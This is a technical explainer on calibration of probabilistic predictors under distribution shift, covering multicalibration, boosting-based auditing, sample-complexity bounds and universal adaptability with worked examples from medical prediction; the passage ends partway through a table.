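# Multicalibration and multi-domain calibration under distribution shift

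## Calibration and why it can fail on a new population

A predictor that outputs probabilities is calibrated if those probabilities match how often the event happens. If it gives a group of patients a 30% risk of relapse, about 30% of them should relapse. Calibration depends on the population as well as the predictor, so a model that is calibrated at the hospital that built it can be badly miscalibrated at another, where the patients are older or the treatment differs. Multicalibration and multi-domain calibration are families of methods meant to prevent this before anyone has outcome data from the new population. Multicalibration, which was introduced in 2018 as a criterion for fairness between groups, makes a predictor calibrated within many overlapping groups of one population. Multi-domain calibration makes a single predictor calibrated in each of several populations, such as the patients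 of different hospitals.

### Calibration and its error

Write X for the inputs (a patient's age, test results and so on), Y for an outcome that equals 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and f(X) for the predictor's score, a number between 0 and 1. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, a survey of the theory, call f perfectly calibrated when

E[Y | f(X) = v] = v, for every score v that f outputs.

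The left side is the average of Y among the cases with score v. When Y is 0 or 1, this average is the fraction of those cases in which the event occurs.

Calibrated scores are useful because a person can act on them as if they were true probabilities. In Gopalan and Hu's example, carrying an umbrella on a dry day has a loss of 0.1, and being without one on a wet day has a loss of 0.9. Someone who knew the true chance of rain would do best to carry the umbrella whenever that chance is at least 0.1. Someone who has only a calibrated forecast should use the same threshold, because no other rule based on the forecast alone does better on average.

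Real predictors are never exactly calibrated, so practitioners measure the size of the failure. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE):

ECE = E | E[Y | f(X)] − f(X) |.

Calibration error is the gap between each score and the frequency of the event among cases with that score, averaged over the population. In a finite dataset, few cases share exactly the same score, so in practice one sorts the scores into bins, compares the average score with the event frequency in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the bin's share of the cases. *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the common version for classifiers with many classes, in which the score is the classifier's confidence in its top class and the event is that the top class is correct.

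A known defect of ECE is that a tiny change in the scores can change it greatly. Suppose two equally likely cases have outcomes 0 and 1, and both are scored at 0.5. The ECE is zero. If the scores change to 0.499 and 0.501 respectively, each score identifies a single case whose outcome is certain, and the ECE jumps to 0.499. Binning hides this jump unless a bin boundary falls at 0.5. Small differences in reported ECE are therefore somewhat unreliable, but the failures under shift described below are far too large for binning to explain.

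Calibration is easy to repair with enough labelled data (cases with known outcomes) from the right population. Roth's draft textbook *Uncertain* gives a one-step method, which replaces every score v with the frequency of the event among cases that received v. The new scores are perfectly calibrated on that population, and their squared error is lower by exactly the average squared calibration error of the old scores.

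### An average over one population

Calibration alone is a weak requirement. A predictor that ignores its inputs and gives every case the base rate, the overall frequency of the event, is perfectly calibrated, because every case gets the same score and the event happens at that rate across all cases. *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) uses this predictor to distinguish calibration from informativeness. A weather service that forecasts a 30% chance of rain every day in a place where it rains on 30% of days is calibrated, but its forecasts don't help anyone choose a day for a picnic.

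Calibration also averages over everyone who shares a score, so errors in opposite directions can cancel. Gopalan and Hu describe a disease-risk model that is calibrated over all patients but miscalibrated for those with a particular medical history. If there are few such patients, they barely affect the overall error, but a doctor would still be wrong to trust the model for them.

The same cancellation makes calibration fragile when the population changes. Suppose a model is built on a population of patients split equally between two groups, A and B. The event happens to 80% of group A and 40% of group B. The overall rate is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.6, so a constant score of 0.6 is calibrated. This score is 0.2 too low for A and 0.2 too high for B, but the errors cancel because the groups are the same size.

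In a population where only 10% of patients belong to A, each patient's risk is the same as before, but the overall rate is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.44, so the constant score is too high by 0.16. If a is the share of patients in A, the error is 0.4 × |a − 0.5|, which is zero only at the original mix, a = 0.5. A predictor that gives 0.8 to A and 0.4 to B is calibrated at every value of a, because patients with the same score all have the same risk.

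### Source, target and the kinds of shift

The population that supplies the labelled training data is the source. The population where the predictor will be used is the target. A domain is any one of several distinct populations or settings that data come from. It is often a hospital, but Butler, Riley and colleagues (2026), in *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare*, note that it can equally be a period of time or a particular study, and many papers say "environment" instead. Source and target can differ in several ways:

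- Covariate shift: the mix of inputs X changes while the chance of Y given X stays the same. A model built on younger patients meets older ones.
- Concept shift: the chance of Y given the observed inputs changes. A hospital revises its treatment protocol, and patients with the same records now fare differently.
- Label shift: the base rate of Y changes while the distribution of X given Y stays the same. A disease is more common at one hospital than at another, but sick patients show the same symptoms at both.

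These are pure cases. Butler and colleagues say that in healthcare mixtures are more common than not.

The type of shift also depends on which variables are recorded. In the A/B example, the change is a covariate shift if group membership is among the inputs. If membership is not recorded and the recorded inputs carry no information about it, the change is a concept shift, because patients with identical recorded inputs have a 60% risk in the source and a 44% risk in the target. The groupwise predictor, which would have stayed calibrated, can't be built in this case because it requires distinguishing A from B.

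### Reweighting the source

Under covariate shift there is an exact way to compute target averages from source data. Let p_source(x) and p_target(x) be the probabilities (or densities) of input x in the two populations. The density ratio

w(x) = p_target(x) / p_source(x)

is how many times more likely a case with input x is in the target than in the source. For any function g of inputs and outcome,

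E_target[g(X, Y)] = E_source[w(X) g(X, Y)].

In Roth's proof, let m(x) be the average of g(x, Y) at input x, which under covariate shift is the same function in both populations. The right side is the sum over x of p_source(x) × w(x) × m(x). The factor p_source(x) cancels with the denominator of w(x), leaving the sum of p_target(x) × m(x), which is the left side. The cancellation requires the source to contain every kind of case that the target contains, since no weight can recover cases that never appear.

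In the A/B example, w is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 for group A and 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 for group B. The weighted source average of Y is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1.8 × 0.4 = 0.44, the target's true rate. The identity also shows why the constant score fails on the target. If g is the prediction error, Y − 0.6, its source average is zero because group A's average error of +0.2 cancels group B's −0.2. With weights of 0.2 and 1.8, the average becomes 0.02 − 0.18 = −0.16.

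Covariate shift can leave calibration intact. Dong, Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Expectation Consistency Loss*, prove that the frequency of the event at each score stays the same from source to target exactly when the average true probability among the cases with that score stays the same. This can hold even when the inputs change a lot. In their illustration, the inputs shift from mostly negative to mostly positive, but the score and the true probability are both symmetric around zero, so the average true probability at each score does not change. This seems to be rare with real images. When Dong and colleagues calibrated a classifier on ImageNet photographs and then tested it on sketches, its ECE rose from about 1.5% to 55.8%.

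The classical remedy is reweighting, which uses a sample of inputs from the target to estimate the weights w and needs no target outcomes. Roth shows that the resulting error in a target average of g is at most the largest absolute value of g times the average absolute error of the estimated weights over the source. But w can be very large where the source has few cases, which makes the estimates unstable, and each new target needs its own weights.

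The identity also fails outright under concept shift, and the type of shift cannot be identified from a difference in inputs alone. Butler and colleagues imagine a sepsis model that stops working when it moves to a second hospital. Investigators see that the inputs are distributed differently and reweight the data, but this helps little. The two hospitals use different monitoring equipment, so the same patient produces different readings, and a given reading no longer carries the same risk of sepsis.

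### Cancer surgery at six hospitals

*Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts* (Bertsimas, Gao and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models stay calibrated when applied to patients from other hospitals. The patients had all undergone surgery for colorectal cancer that had spread to the liver, at six academic centres in the United States, Europe and Japan. The researchers trained models of five-year recurrence risk on one centre's patients and tested them on the others', keeping patients who had surgery alone separate from those who also had chemotherapy. They measured calibration by the average absolute gap between predicted and observed risk, which is in effect an expected calibration error.

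Models trained on surgery-alone patients at Johns Hopkins had an error below 0.10 in Rotterdam and Yokohama, but nearly 0.35 in Graz, where outcomes were very different. About 62% of Graz patients were free of recurrence after five years, against 22% at Hopkins, 25% in Rotterdam and 24% in Yokohama. Predicting the Hopkins recurrence rate for every Graz patient would give an error of 0.40, so using the recorded risk factors (number and size of tumours, lymph node status and others) seems to have reduced the error only slightly. This may reflect concept shift, but a model trained on 157 patients may also have fitted poorly, and the study does not separate the two explanations.

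Across all pairs of centres, calibration error rose with the statistical distance between the two populations, with a rank correlation of 0.61 for surgery alone and 0.74 for surgery with chemotherapy. Each correlation comes from pairing only five groups of patients, so the direction is more certain than the exact values. If the Hopkins models had been tested only on patients from Rotterdam and Yokohama, they would have appeared to work everywhere.

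The Graz model resembled the constant predictor when it was applied at the Cleveland Clinic, another low-risk centre. It was well calibrated there, but it gave nearly all patients a risk between 0.2 and 0.45, and using it to decide who should have chemotherapy was hardly better than treating everyone.

### Calibrating before the target is known

Five-year recurrence takes five years to observe, and a predictor has to give usable scores in a new population in the meantime. If the developer had labelled cases from that population, the problem would mostly disappear, because Roth's one-step repair could run on them directly. Without them, the developer has to find out what can be done with source labels alone so that calibration holds later in the new population.

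Recalibrating a model on source labels does not ensure that it is calibrated on a new population. The most common method is temperature scaling, which divides a classifier's raw outputs by a single number chosen to fit labelled data. Bahi (2026), in *When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?*, points out that a number chosen on the source is the wrong number after a shift. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports that, for satellite image models under fairly heavy simulated cloud, temperature scaling fitted on clear images barely changed the ECE, which was 0.403 with scaling and 0.400 without it.

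Without target labels, no method can succeed on every possible target. Two targets can have identical inputs, with 10% from group A and 90% from group B, while A's risk is still 0.8 in one and has dropped to 0.5 in the other. A procedure that uses only source labels and target inputs has the same information in both cases, so it must give both targets the same scores, and the scores for A will be wrong in at least one. Roth concludes more generally that a guarantee without target labels needs an assumption about how the target may differ from the source.

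Multicalibration and multi-domain calibration rely on different assumptions of this kind. In multicalibration, the developer works within a single source, chooses a large collection of groups, which may overlap, and adjusts the predictor until its scores are calibrated in each group. The developer hopes that a future target will be a new mixture of these groups. In multi-domain calibration, the developer starts with labelled data from several domains, such as five hospitals, and looks for one predictor whose scores are calibrated in each. The developer hopes that scores calibrated in all five hospitals depend on something stable enough to hold in a sixth.

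## Calibration on many overlapping groups

The idea of calibrating on many groups at once comes from *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017). Its main example is a lender that predicts who will repay a mortgage. Members of a disadvantaged community are, on average, unlikely to repay, and the lender's algorithm gives all of them the same low score. If that score equals the community's repayment rate, the algorithm is calibrated on the community. But the lender will then turn away every member who would have repaid, including people whose records set them apart from the rest.

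Calibrating on a few large groups, such as those defined by race or sex, does not help these applicants, because nobody listed them as a group. Calibrating on every possible subset of people would help, but it is infeasible because some subsets contain only one person, so the developer would need to know everyone's exact probability. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues instead propose calibrating on every group that a simple rule can pick out from the inputs. One kind of rule combines four attributes, such as female, over 60, diabetic and non-smoking. With 20 yes/no attributes, there are 77,520 groups of this kind, and each person belongs to 4,845 of them.

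### Multiaccuracy and multicalibration

Let C be the chosen collection of groups, and for each group let g(X) equal 1 for members and 0 for everyone else. A predictor f is multiaccurate on C, with tolerance α, if

| E[Y − f(X) | g(X) = 1] | ≤ α, for every g in C.

In words, the average score in each group is within α of the event's frequency in that group. Multicalibration applies the same condition at each score separately:

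| E[Y − v | g(X) = 1, f(X) = v] | ≤ α, for every g in C and every score v.

The original definition lets the condition fail on up to a fraction α of each group, because a score that only a few members receive cannot be checked with limited data. Multicalibration with tolerance α implies multiaccuracy with tolerance 2α, because the scores that meet the condition contribute at most α to the group's average error and the exempt fraction contributes at most another α.

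Groups can also have degrees of membership. Ye and Li (2026), in *Multicalibration Boosting*, use a definition in which a real-valued grouping function h weights the cases. Multiaccuracy then means that

| E[h(X) (Y − f(X))] | ≤ α, for every h in the collection.

For multicalibration, h may depend on the score as well as the inputs. A typical h is a weight based on X times an indicator that equals 1 when the score lies in a given interval. The size of h must be limited, since doubling h doubles the error. If h is a 0/1 indicator, the expectation is the group's average error times its share of the population, so a fixed α is a looser requirement for small groups than for large ones.

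Noarov and Roth (2026), in *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction*, describe the same property as calibration that holds after reweighting the cases by any function in the collection. This fairness criterion is relevant to distribution shift because the density ratio also reweights cases.

### Right on average, wrong at every score

A small example shows how the two conditions differ. Groups G and not-G are equal in size, and in each group half the cases have a score of 0.3 and half have a score of 0.7.

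| Group | Score | Share of all cases | Event frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| G | 0.3 | 25% | 0.5 |
| G | 0.7 | 25% | 0.5 |
| not-G | 0.3 | 25% | 0.1 |
| not-G | 0.7 | 25% | 0.9 |

The predictor is perfectly calibrated over the whole population, since the event occurs in (0.5 + 0.1)/2 = 0.3 of the cases that score 0.3 and in (0.5 + 0.9)/2 = 0.7 of those that score 0.7. It is also perfectly multiaccurate, because the average score and the event frequency are both 0.5 in each group. But it isn't multicalibrated, because in G the event frequency is 0.5 whether the score is 0.3 or 0.7.

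Suppose the target consists only of G. The ECE rises from 0 to 0.2. The average prediction is still right, so a hospital could use it to estimate how many of its patients will relapse, but a doctor who used the scores to decide which patients to treat would be choosing at random. The ECE is also 0.2 on a target made only of not-G, where the scores are too close to the middle.

A predictor that gives 0.5 to every case in G, and either 0.1 or 0.9 to each case in not-G, is multicalibrated on the two groups. So is a predictor that always gives 0.5, because the event's frequency is 0.5 in both groups. Like ordinary calibration, multicalibration therefore doesn't guarantee informative scores. The groups in the collection determine how much the predictor must distinguish between cases.

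### Why a solution always exists

Even with thousands of overlapping groups, one predictor always satisfies every requirement exactly: the true probability given the inputs, p\*(x) = E[Y | X = x]. Correcting an imperfect predictor for one group can still make it worse for another. For example, raising the scores of older patients also raises those of older diabetics, who may already have been scored too high.

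To see this, take any grouping function h(X, f(X)) and set f = p\*. For a fixed input x, the value of h is a fixed number, and the average of Y − p\*(x) is zero by the definition of p\*. The product therefore averages to zero at every x, and so it averages to zero over the population:

E[h(X, p\*(X)) (Y − p\*(X))] = 0.

The argument works because h depends only on X (the score is a function of X). It fails for a group such as "patients who relapsed", where the event's frequency is 1 by definition, whatever p\* is.

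The argument also relies on the predictor estimating an average. Noarov and Roth (2023) prove in *The Statistical Scope of Multicalibration* that, under mild technical conditions, a multicalibrated predictor of a continuous property of the outcome is possible only if the property is elicitable. This means that some loss function is lowest, on average, when the forecaster reports the property's true value. Squared error does this for the average, but no loss does it for the variance. Suppose Y is always 0 for half the cases and always 1 for the other half, and the inputs reveal which half a case is in. The true variance given the inputs is then 0 in every case. A predictor that reports this true variance is still miscalibrated, because the outcomes across all the cases where it predicts 0 have a variance of 0.25.

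The true probabilities are usually too complicated to learn from data, so a developer needs a simpler predictor that approximately meets the same requirements.

### The boosting algorithm

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues find one by repeated correction. In outline, with the choice of the worst slice taken from later versions, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Start with any predictor, such as a trained model or a constant score of 0.5.
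2. Audit it. Divide the scores into narrow bands, and for each combination of a group and a band (a slice), use labelled data to compare the average score with the event's frequency.
3. Find the slice with the largest gap, ignoring slices that hold too few cases.
4. Add the gap to the score of every case in that slice. If this takes a score below 0 or above 1, move it back to the nearest end of the range.
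5. Repeat from step 2 until no gap exceeds the tolerance.

This is a form of boosting, which builds a predictor as a sum of simple corrections, each fitted to the errors that remain.

In the G/not-G example, all four slices have a gap of 0.2, so the algorithm can begin with any of them. If it begins with the cases in G that have a score of 0.3, the event's frequency is 0.5, so the gap is +0.2 and the new score is 0.5. Before the correction, every score in the population was 0.2 away from the true probability, so the average squared distance was 0.04. A quarter of the cases now have a distance of zero, and the average falls to 0.03. Correcting the other three slices one at a time lowers it to 0.02, 0.01 and then 0.

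The first correction also raises the ECE over the whole population from zero to 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05, because the only cases left with a score of 0.3 are those in not-G, whose event frequency is 0.1. Correcting one slice can make calibration worse on another, and this happens routinely when groups overlap, so calibration error is not a reliable measure of the algorithm's progress.

Squared error is, because it falls at every correction. Let a slice contain a share m of the population, and let δ be its gap, the average of Y − f(X) within it. Adding δ to the scores reduces the slice's average squared error by

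E[(Y − f)² − (Y − f − δ)²] = 2δ E[Y − f] − δ² = 2δ² − δ² = δ²,

where the expectations are over the slice. The whole population's squared error therefore falls by mδ². In the example this is 0.25 × 0.2² = 0.01, as found above. Moving a score back into the range from 0 to 1 can only bring it closer to the true probability. In practice the developer has only an estimate of the gap, r, and the reduction is m(δ² − (r − δ)²). This is positive as long as the estimate is off by less than the gap itself.

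Squared error cannot fall below zero, so the corrections must end. If every group contains at least a share γ of the population, Hébert-Johnson and colleagues show that the number of corrections is at most a constant times 1/(α²γ) for multiaccuracy and, with score bands of width α, a constant times 1/(α⁴γ) for multicalibration. When α and γ are both 0.1, these limits are 1,000 and 100,000, ignoring the constants. Neither limit depends on the number of groups. The finished predictor is also only moderately complex, since it computes a score by starting from the initial value and applying the corrections in order.

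The number of groups does affect how long each audit takes. Checking 77,520 groups one by one is feasible, but richer collections are far too large for this. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that finding a miscalibrated group is, in general, as hard as weak agnostic learning. In that problem, a learner must find a rule that is at least slightly correlated with noisy labels whenever the collection contains a better one. Computer scientists believe this is intractable for many collections.

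### Auditing with a regression model

Practical versions, known as MCBoost, avoid the exhaustive search by fitting an ordinary regression model, called the auditor, to the predictor's errors. The auditor may be a linear regression, a decision tree or a constant for each group. In Ye and Li's version, the developer splits the labelled data in two, fits an auditor within each band of scores on one part, and uses the other part to find which of the fitted functions is most strongly correlated with the errors. The algorithm then moves the scores a step to reduce that correlation. It stops when the largest correlation, divided by the size of the function, is at most α.

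An auditor searches a limited set of functions, the audit class, but the final predictor can be calibrated on a larger one. Ye and Li prove that, with unlimited data and suitable steps, the algorithm converges to a predictor whose errors are uncorrelated with every function in the span of the audit class, meaning all weighted sums of audit functions and all limits of such sums. This predictor has the lowest expected loss of any that can be reached by adding a function in the span to the starting predictor. Errors uncorrelated with two functions are also uncorrelated with their weighted sums by simple algebra, so the theorem's contribution is the proof that the algorithm converges to such a predictor. The proof requires that the loss is smooth and that the auditor always finds at least a fixed fraction κ of the largest correlation available.

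The gain from the span depends on the auditor. Sums of decision trees can approximate very complicated functions, even if each tree is small. With a fixed list of groups, the span contains only weighted sums of their indicators, which leave out intersections. Suppose a population divides equally into older diabetics, older non-diabetics, younger diabetics and younger non-diabetics. Scores are 0.1 too low for older diabetics and younger non-diabetics, and 0.1 too high for the other two groups. The average error is then zero among older patients, younger patients, diabetics and non-diabetics, so an auditor that checks only those four groups detects no error. A tree that splits on both age and diabetes can represent the error.

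With finite data the guarantee is weaker. Ye and Li show that when the algorithm stops, the correlation between the errors and any function h in the span is at most 2α/κ times the root mean square of h. For a group that makes up a share q of the population, the average error is therefore at most 2α/(κ√q). With α = 0.01 and a perfect auditor (κ = 1), this limit is 0.028 for a group containing half the population, but 0.2 for a group containing 1% of it. In practice κ is also unknown, and an auditor that is bad at finding errors will stop the algorithm before they are corrected.

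### When to stop, and what calibration costs

The proof that each correction lowers squared error applies to gaps that exist in the population. Gaps measured in a sample are partly noise, and an algorithm that runs long enough will start fitting that noise. Ye and Li studied this in simulations with a numerical outcome, where calibration means the average outcome matches the prediction. The outcome depended on five continuous variables and two yes/no variables representing gender and ethnicity.

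Error on new data first fell and then rose as the corrections accumulated. It was lowest at nearly the same total amount of correction whether the steps were large or small, and this low point came later with more data. Choosing the stopping point by cross-validation, in which the developer repeatedly holds out part of the data for testing, worked well in every setting tried.

They also found that using more groups and finer score bands improved calibration but could slightly raise overall squared error, especially when it divided the data into many small cells. At its best stopping point, MCBoost did no worse than the naive baseline and no better than ordinary boosting, which aims only at overall accuracy. The loss of accuracy is therefore relative to a model trained on the same data for accuracy alone.

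This is compatible with the proof by Hébert-Johnson and colleagues that, for any set of predictors, there is a multicalibrated predictor whose squared error exceeds that of the best in the set by less than 6α. The bound is loose unless α is very small. At α = 0.05 it allows an excess of up to 0.30, while the average squared distance between a constant score of 0.5 and the true probabilities is at most 0.25.

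### What the auditor can and cannot find

Ye and Li's simulations began with either a linear model or a random forest, a flexible model that averages many decision trees. The forest often had lower squared error overall but larger bias within the four demographic groups, so good overall accuracy is not evidence that a model is calibrated within groups. The linear model did well on bias because, when the group variables are among its inputs, least-squares fitting forces the average error associated with each of them to zero on the training data.

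They then compared three auditors: a constant, a linear regression and a tree.

- When the algorithm did not treat the demographic groups separately, the constant auditor achieved little, because all it could do was move everyone in a score band up or down together. The linear and tree auditors, which used the other variables, reduced both bias and squared error much more.
- When the algorithm audited each demographic group separately, even the constant auditor noticeably reduced bias, though squared error improved only a little.
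- Increasing the number of score bands made little difference to bias within groups.
- When the researchers removed the group variables from both the original model and the audit, no auditor appreciably reduced the groups' bias. Trees failed along with the rest.

The last result matters most when the population changes. As with groups A and B when membership is not recorded, the only remedy would be to record the missing variable or a proxy for it. More data or a more flexible auditor would not help.

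Ye and Li also tested subgroups with curved boundaries that nobody had specified in advance. Tree auditors substantially reduced bias and squared error on these subgroups, while constant and linear auditors reduced them only slightly. Ye and Li recommend building the audit class around the groups or shifts the developer expects, and using trees when little is known beforehand.

### How much labelled data it takes

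Estimating one frequency to within ε takes roughly 1/ε² cases. Estimating it for many groups at once takes a number of cases that grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups. For multiaccuracy, the bound of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues, leaving out constants and smaller factors, is log|C|/(α²γ), where |C| is the number of groups. With the 77,520 groups above, α = 0.05 and γ = 0.1, this comes to about 45,000 cases.

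Their bound for multicalibration, log|C|/(α^5.5 γ^1.5), is much larger, at about five billion cases with the same numbers. Multicalibration is harder because the slices depend on the current scores, which change with every correction. The algorithm therefore chooses each new question based on earlier answers from the same data, which can easily lead it to fit noise. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues limit this overfitting by answering the questions through a differentially private procedure, which adds noise so that no answer depends much on any single record.

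Later algorithms need far fewer cases. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (Collina, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measures error by computing the ECE within each group, weighting it by the group's size and taking the largest value. To bring this error down to ε, the original algorithm needs about 1/ε⁷ cases, and other published methods range from 1/ε³ to 1/ε¹⁰. The paper proves that 1/ε³ is both sufficient and necessary, up to logarithmic factors, if the number of groups may grow as ε shrinks. With ε = 0.05 and 77,520 groups, this is about 90,000 cases, again ignoring constants.

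A rough calculation explains the exponent. If the predictor uses K score levels, rounding to the nearest level causes an error of about 1/K, and the noise in n cases adds up over the K levels to an error of about √(K/n). Keeping the rounding error below ε requires about 1/ε levels, and with that many levels, keeping the noise error below ε requires about 1/ε³ cases.

To show that no method can do better, Collina and colleagues construct a population with about 1/ε different inputs, in which the event becomes steadily more frequent from one input to the next. A small collection of groups is enough to force any multicalibrated predictor to be nearly right at every input. A method must therefore estimate each input's frequency to within about ε, which takes about 1/ε² cases per input and 1/ε³ in total. Ordinary calibration needs only 1/ε², since a constant score equal to the base rate achieves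 it. At ε = 0.01, ordinary calibration needs about 10,000 cases and multicalibration about a million.

The need for extra cases disappears if the number of groups is fixed and small. Ten groups divide the population into at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 cells according to which groups a case belongs to, and predicting the observed frequency in each cell takes about 1,024/ε² cases. This is fewer than 1/ε³ only if ε is below about 0.001, so in practice the exception helps mainly when there are very few groups.

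Ye and Li's requirement grows only as 1/α². This is consistent with the lower bound because they limit the correlation between the errors and one function at a time, while the ECE adds up the errors at all score levels. Many small errors can each stay within Ye and Li's limit and still add up to a large ECE.

A stricter version, swap multicalibration, allows the worst group to differ at each score level. For predictions made one after another, *Improved Bounds for Swap Multicalibration and Swap Omniprediction* gives an algorithm whose total error over T predictions grows as T^(2/3), improving on the previous best of T^(7/8). Its average error is therefore about T^(−1/3), so reaching an average error of ε again takes about 1/ε³ cases.

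The algorithm that achieves 1/ε³ in Collina and colleagues' analysis outputs a randomised predictor, which draws each score from a distribution, so two patients with identical records can receive different risk scores. Fixing the draws in advance solves this if no single input is common, but if one input accounts for a large share of the population, one unlucky draw can miscalibrate the whole predictor. Collina and colleagues left open whether a deterministic predictor can match the rate, and Noarov and Roth took up the deterministic case two months later.

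### Measuring multicalibration error

Checking a finished predictor raises a similar statistical problem. The simplest measure is the largest ECE in any group, but wide score bins hide errors, and narrow ones contain so few cases that most of the measured error is noise. Small groups make the noise worse, and the maximum over many groups tends to pick out the noisiest one.

Guy, Haimovich and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring multi-calibration*, avoid bins by adapting a classical statistic due to Kuiper. For each group, they sort the cases by score and find the interval of scores over which the errors Y − f(X) add up to the largest total, positive or negative. Dividing the absolute value of that total by the number of cases in the group gives the group's Kuiper error, D. They then compute how much the sum of the errors would vary by chance if the predictor were perfectly calibrated. For a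 group of n cases with equal weights, the standard deviation is

σ = √(sum of f(X)(1 − f(X)) over the group) / n.

The multicalibration error is the largest value of D × σ₀/σ over all groups, where σ₀ is the standard deviation for the whole population. If the scores have a similar distribution in every group, σ₀/σ is the square root of the group's share of the population, so small groups count for less. In tests on public data from a US Census Bureau survey and a 1998 data-mining competition, Guy and colleagues found that the measure became noisy without this weighting.

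In the G/not-G example, the errors within G average +0.2 for half the cases and −0.2 for the other half, so D is 0.1. Since G is half the population, its contribution is 0.1 × √0.5, or about 0.07. Whether a developer could detect this miscalibration depends on the number of cases from G. A perfectly calibrated predictor has an average D of up to about 1.6σ by chance. This is 0.10 with 50 cases from G, as large as the real error, but only 0.03 with 500 cases, which makes the miscalibration easy to detect.

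The developer still has to choose the groups. Guy and colleagues suggest generating them at random from the variables that seem relevant. Their procedure picks a variable, splits the population at that variable's median, keeps one half at random and repeats until only about ten cases remain. It uses every group formed along the way.

The weighting makes the measure more reliable but hides errors in rare groups. A group with 1% of the cases has a weight of about 0.1, so even a Kuiper error of 0.3 counts as only 0.03, less than an error of 0.04 in the whole population. On a target made up mostly of that group, the error would be close to 0.3.

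## Correct averages in populations never seen in training

Some questions about a new population require only an average. A health department may want to know what share of adults in its region will die within 15 years, or a pollster what share of a state's residents voted. Often outcomes are known only for people who live elsewhere or who volunteered for a survey, and these people differ from the population in question. Kim, Kern and colleagues (2022) showed in *Universal adaptability* that a single predictor, audited only on this source data, can estimate such averages in many target populations about as well as the standard statistical method, which has to be redone for each one.

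### Propensity score reweighting

The standard method weights the source cases by the density ratio w, which the analyst estimates through a propensity score. Suppose the analyst pools equal numbers of cases from the source and the target. The propensity score e(x) is the probability that a pooled case with inputs x came from the source, and

w(x) = (1 − e(x)) / e(x).

In the earlier example, group A made up 50% of the source and 10% of the target. A pooled case from A therefore came from the source with probability 0.5/(0.5 + 0.1) = 5/6, and its weight is (1/6)/(5/6) = 0.2, the same as before.

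The propensity score makes estimating w an ordinary prediction problem. The analyst fits a model, usually a logistic regression, to tell source cases from target cases by their inputs, then computes the weighted average of the source outcomes. This is called inverse propensity score weighting.

The result depends on the propensity model. *Pseudo Empirical Likelihood Inference for Non-Probability Survey Samples* (2025), which covers surveys whose participants were not selected with known probabilities, calls valid estimates of the propensity score one of the most crucial issues in analysing such data. The estimators it discusses assume that the score follows a formula chosen in advance and that every member of the target population had some chance of taking part.

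Even correct weights can give a noisy estimate. Suppose group B makes up 1% of the source and 99% of the target. A sample of 1,000 source cases then contains about ten from B. Each of these has a weight of 99, while each case from A has a weight of about 0.01, so the estimate depends almost entirely on the ten or so cases from B.

Kim and colleagues were mainly concerned with the work of repeating the procedure. The findings of one large medical study might be useful to hundreds of hospitals, but each hospital would need a sample of its own patients' inputs, a new propensity model and the study's labelled records. Kim and Kern, in a talk also titled *Universal Adaptability*, point out that this puts the burden on the target communities, which may have few resources. Ye and Li add that privacy constraints can make it hard to return to the raw data repeatedly.

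### One predictor for many targets

The alternative is imputation. The analyst trains a predictor f on the source, applies it to a sample of inputs from the target and averages the scores. The two methods need different data at different times:

| Method | Needed to fit the model | Needed to compute the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | Inputs from the source and from this target | Inputs and outcomes from the source |
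| Imputation | Inputs and outcomes from the source | Inputs from this target |

With imputation, the research team can publish its predictor once. A hospital then only has to average the scores of its own patients.

An ordinary predictor may be badly wrong when used this way. The constant score of 0.6 was calibrated on the source in the A/B example, but imputation with it gives 0.6 in a target where the true rate is 0.44. Kim and colleagues therefore define the property that a predictor needs. Let Σ be the set of propensity models that an analyst might fit, such as all logistic regressions on the recorded inputs. A predictor f is universally adaptable, with tolerance β, if for every target

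| E_target[f(X)] − E_target[Y] | ≤ (error of reweighting with the best-fitting model in Σ) + β.

Under covariate shift, the true probability p\*(x) satisfies this definition with β = 0 because, as Kim and Kern explain, its average over any target's inputs equals that target's average outcome. The definition covers only the shifts described by Σ, however, and a predictor that only has to handle those can be much simpler than p\*.

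### The theorem and its proof

Each propensity model σ in Σ implies a set of weights, c_σ(x) = (1 − σ(x))/σ(x). Kim and colleagues use these weights as the audit class. They require that

| E_source[c_σ(X) (Y − f(X))] | ≤ α, for every σ in Σ.

The predictor's average error on the source must stay small after reweighting by any ratio in the class. The boosting algorithm from the previous section can produce such a predictor from source data alone.

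The distance between the weights that σ implies and the true density ratio is the misspecification error:

Δ(σ) = E_source | w(X) − c_σ(X) |.

The paper's printed formula uses the inverted odds σ/(1 − σ), apparently by mistake, since the proof depends on the difference between the weights themselves. By the theorem, f is universally adaptable under covariate shift with β = α + Δ(σ), for any σ in Σ.

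The proof takes a few lines. By the reweighting identity, the average error in the target is E_source[w (Y − f)]. Choose the σ whose weights are closest to w, and write w as c_σ + (w − c_σ):

E_source[w (Y − f)] = E_source[c_σ (Y − f)] + E_source[(w − c_σ)(Y − f)].

The first term is at most α in size because c_σ is in the audit class. Y and f both lie between 0 and 1, so they differ by at most 1, and the second term is at most Δ(σ) in size. The target error is therefore at most α + Δ(σ). This bound is slightly stronger than the definition requires, since it holds without adding the error of reweighting.

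Reweighting has almost the same guarantee. Its error is |E_source[(c_σ − w) Y]|, which is also at most Δ(σ). The bound for a single predictor fitted for all targets is larger by α. In a particular target the two errors may differ by more than α, since either one can happen to fall well below its bound.

### When the audit class misses the shift

The name "universal adaptability" is slightly too strong, because β depends on the target through Δ. If no model in Σ approximates the true density ratio well, Δ is large and the theorem guarantees very little.

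Suppose the source divides equally into four groups, with these true risks:

| Group | True risk | Score | Share of source | Share of target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older diabetics | 0.6 | 0.5 | 25% | 40% |
| Older non-diabetics | 0.4 | 0.5 | 25% | 10% |
| Younger diabetics | 0.2 | 0.3 | 25% | 10% |
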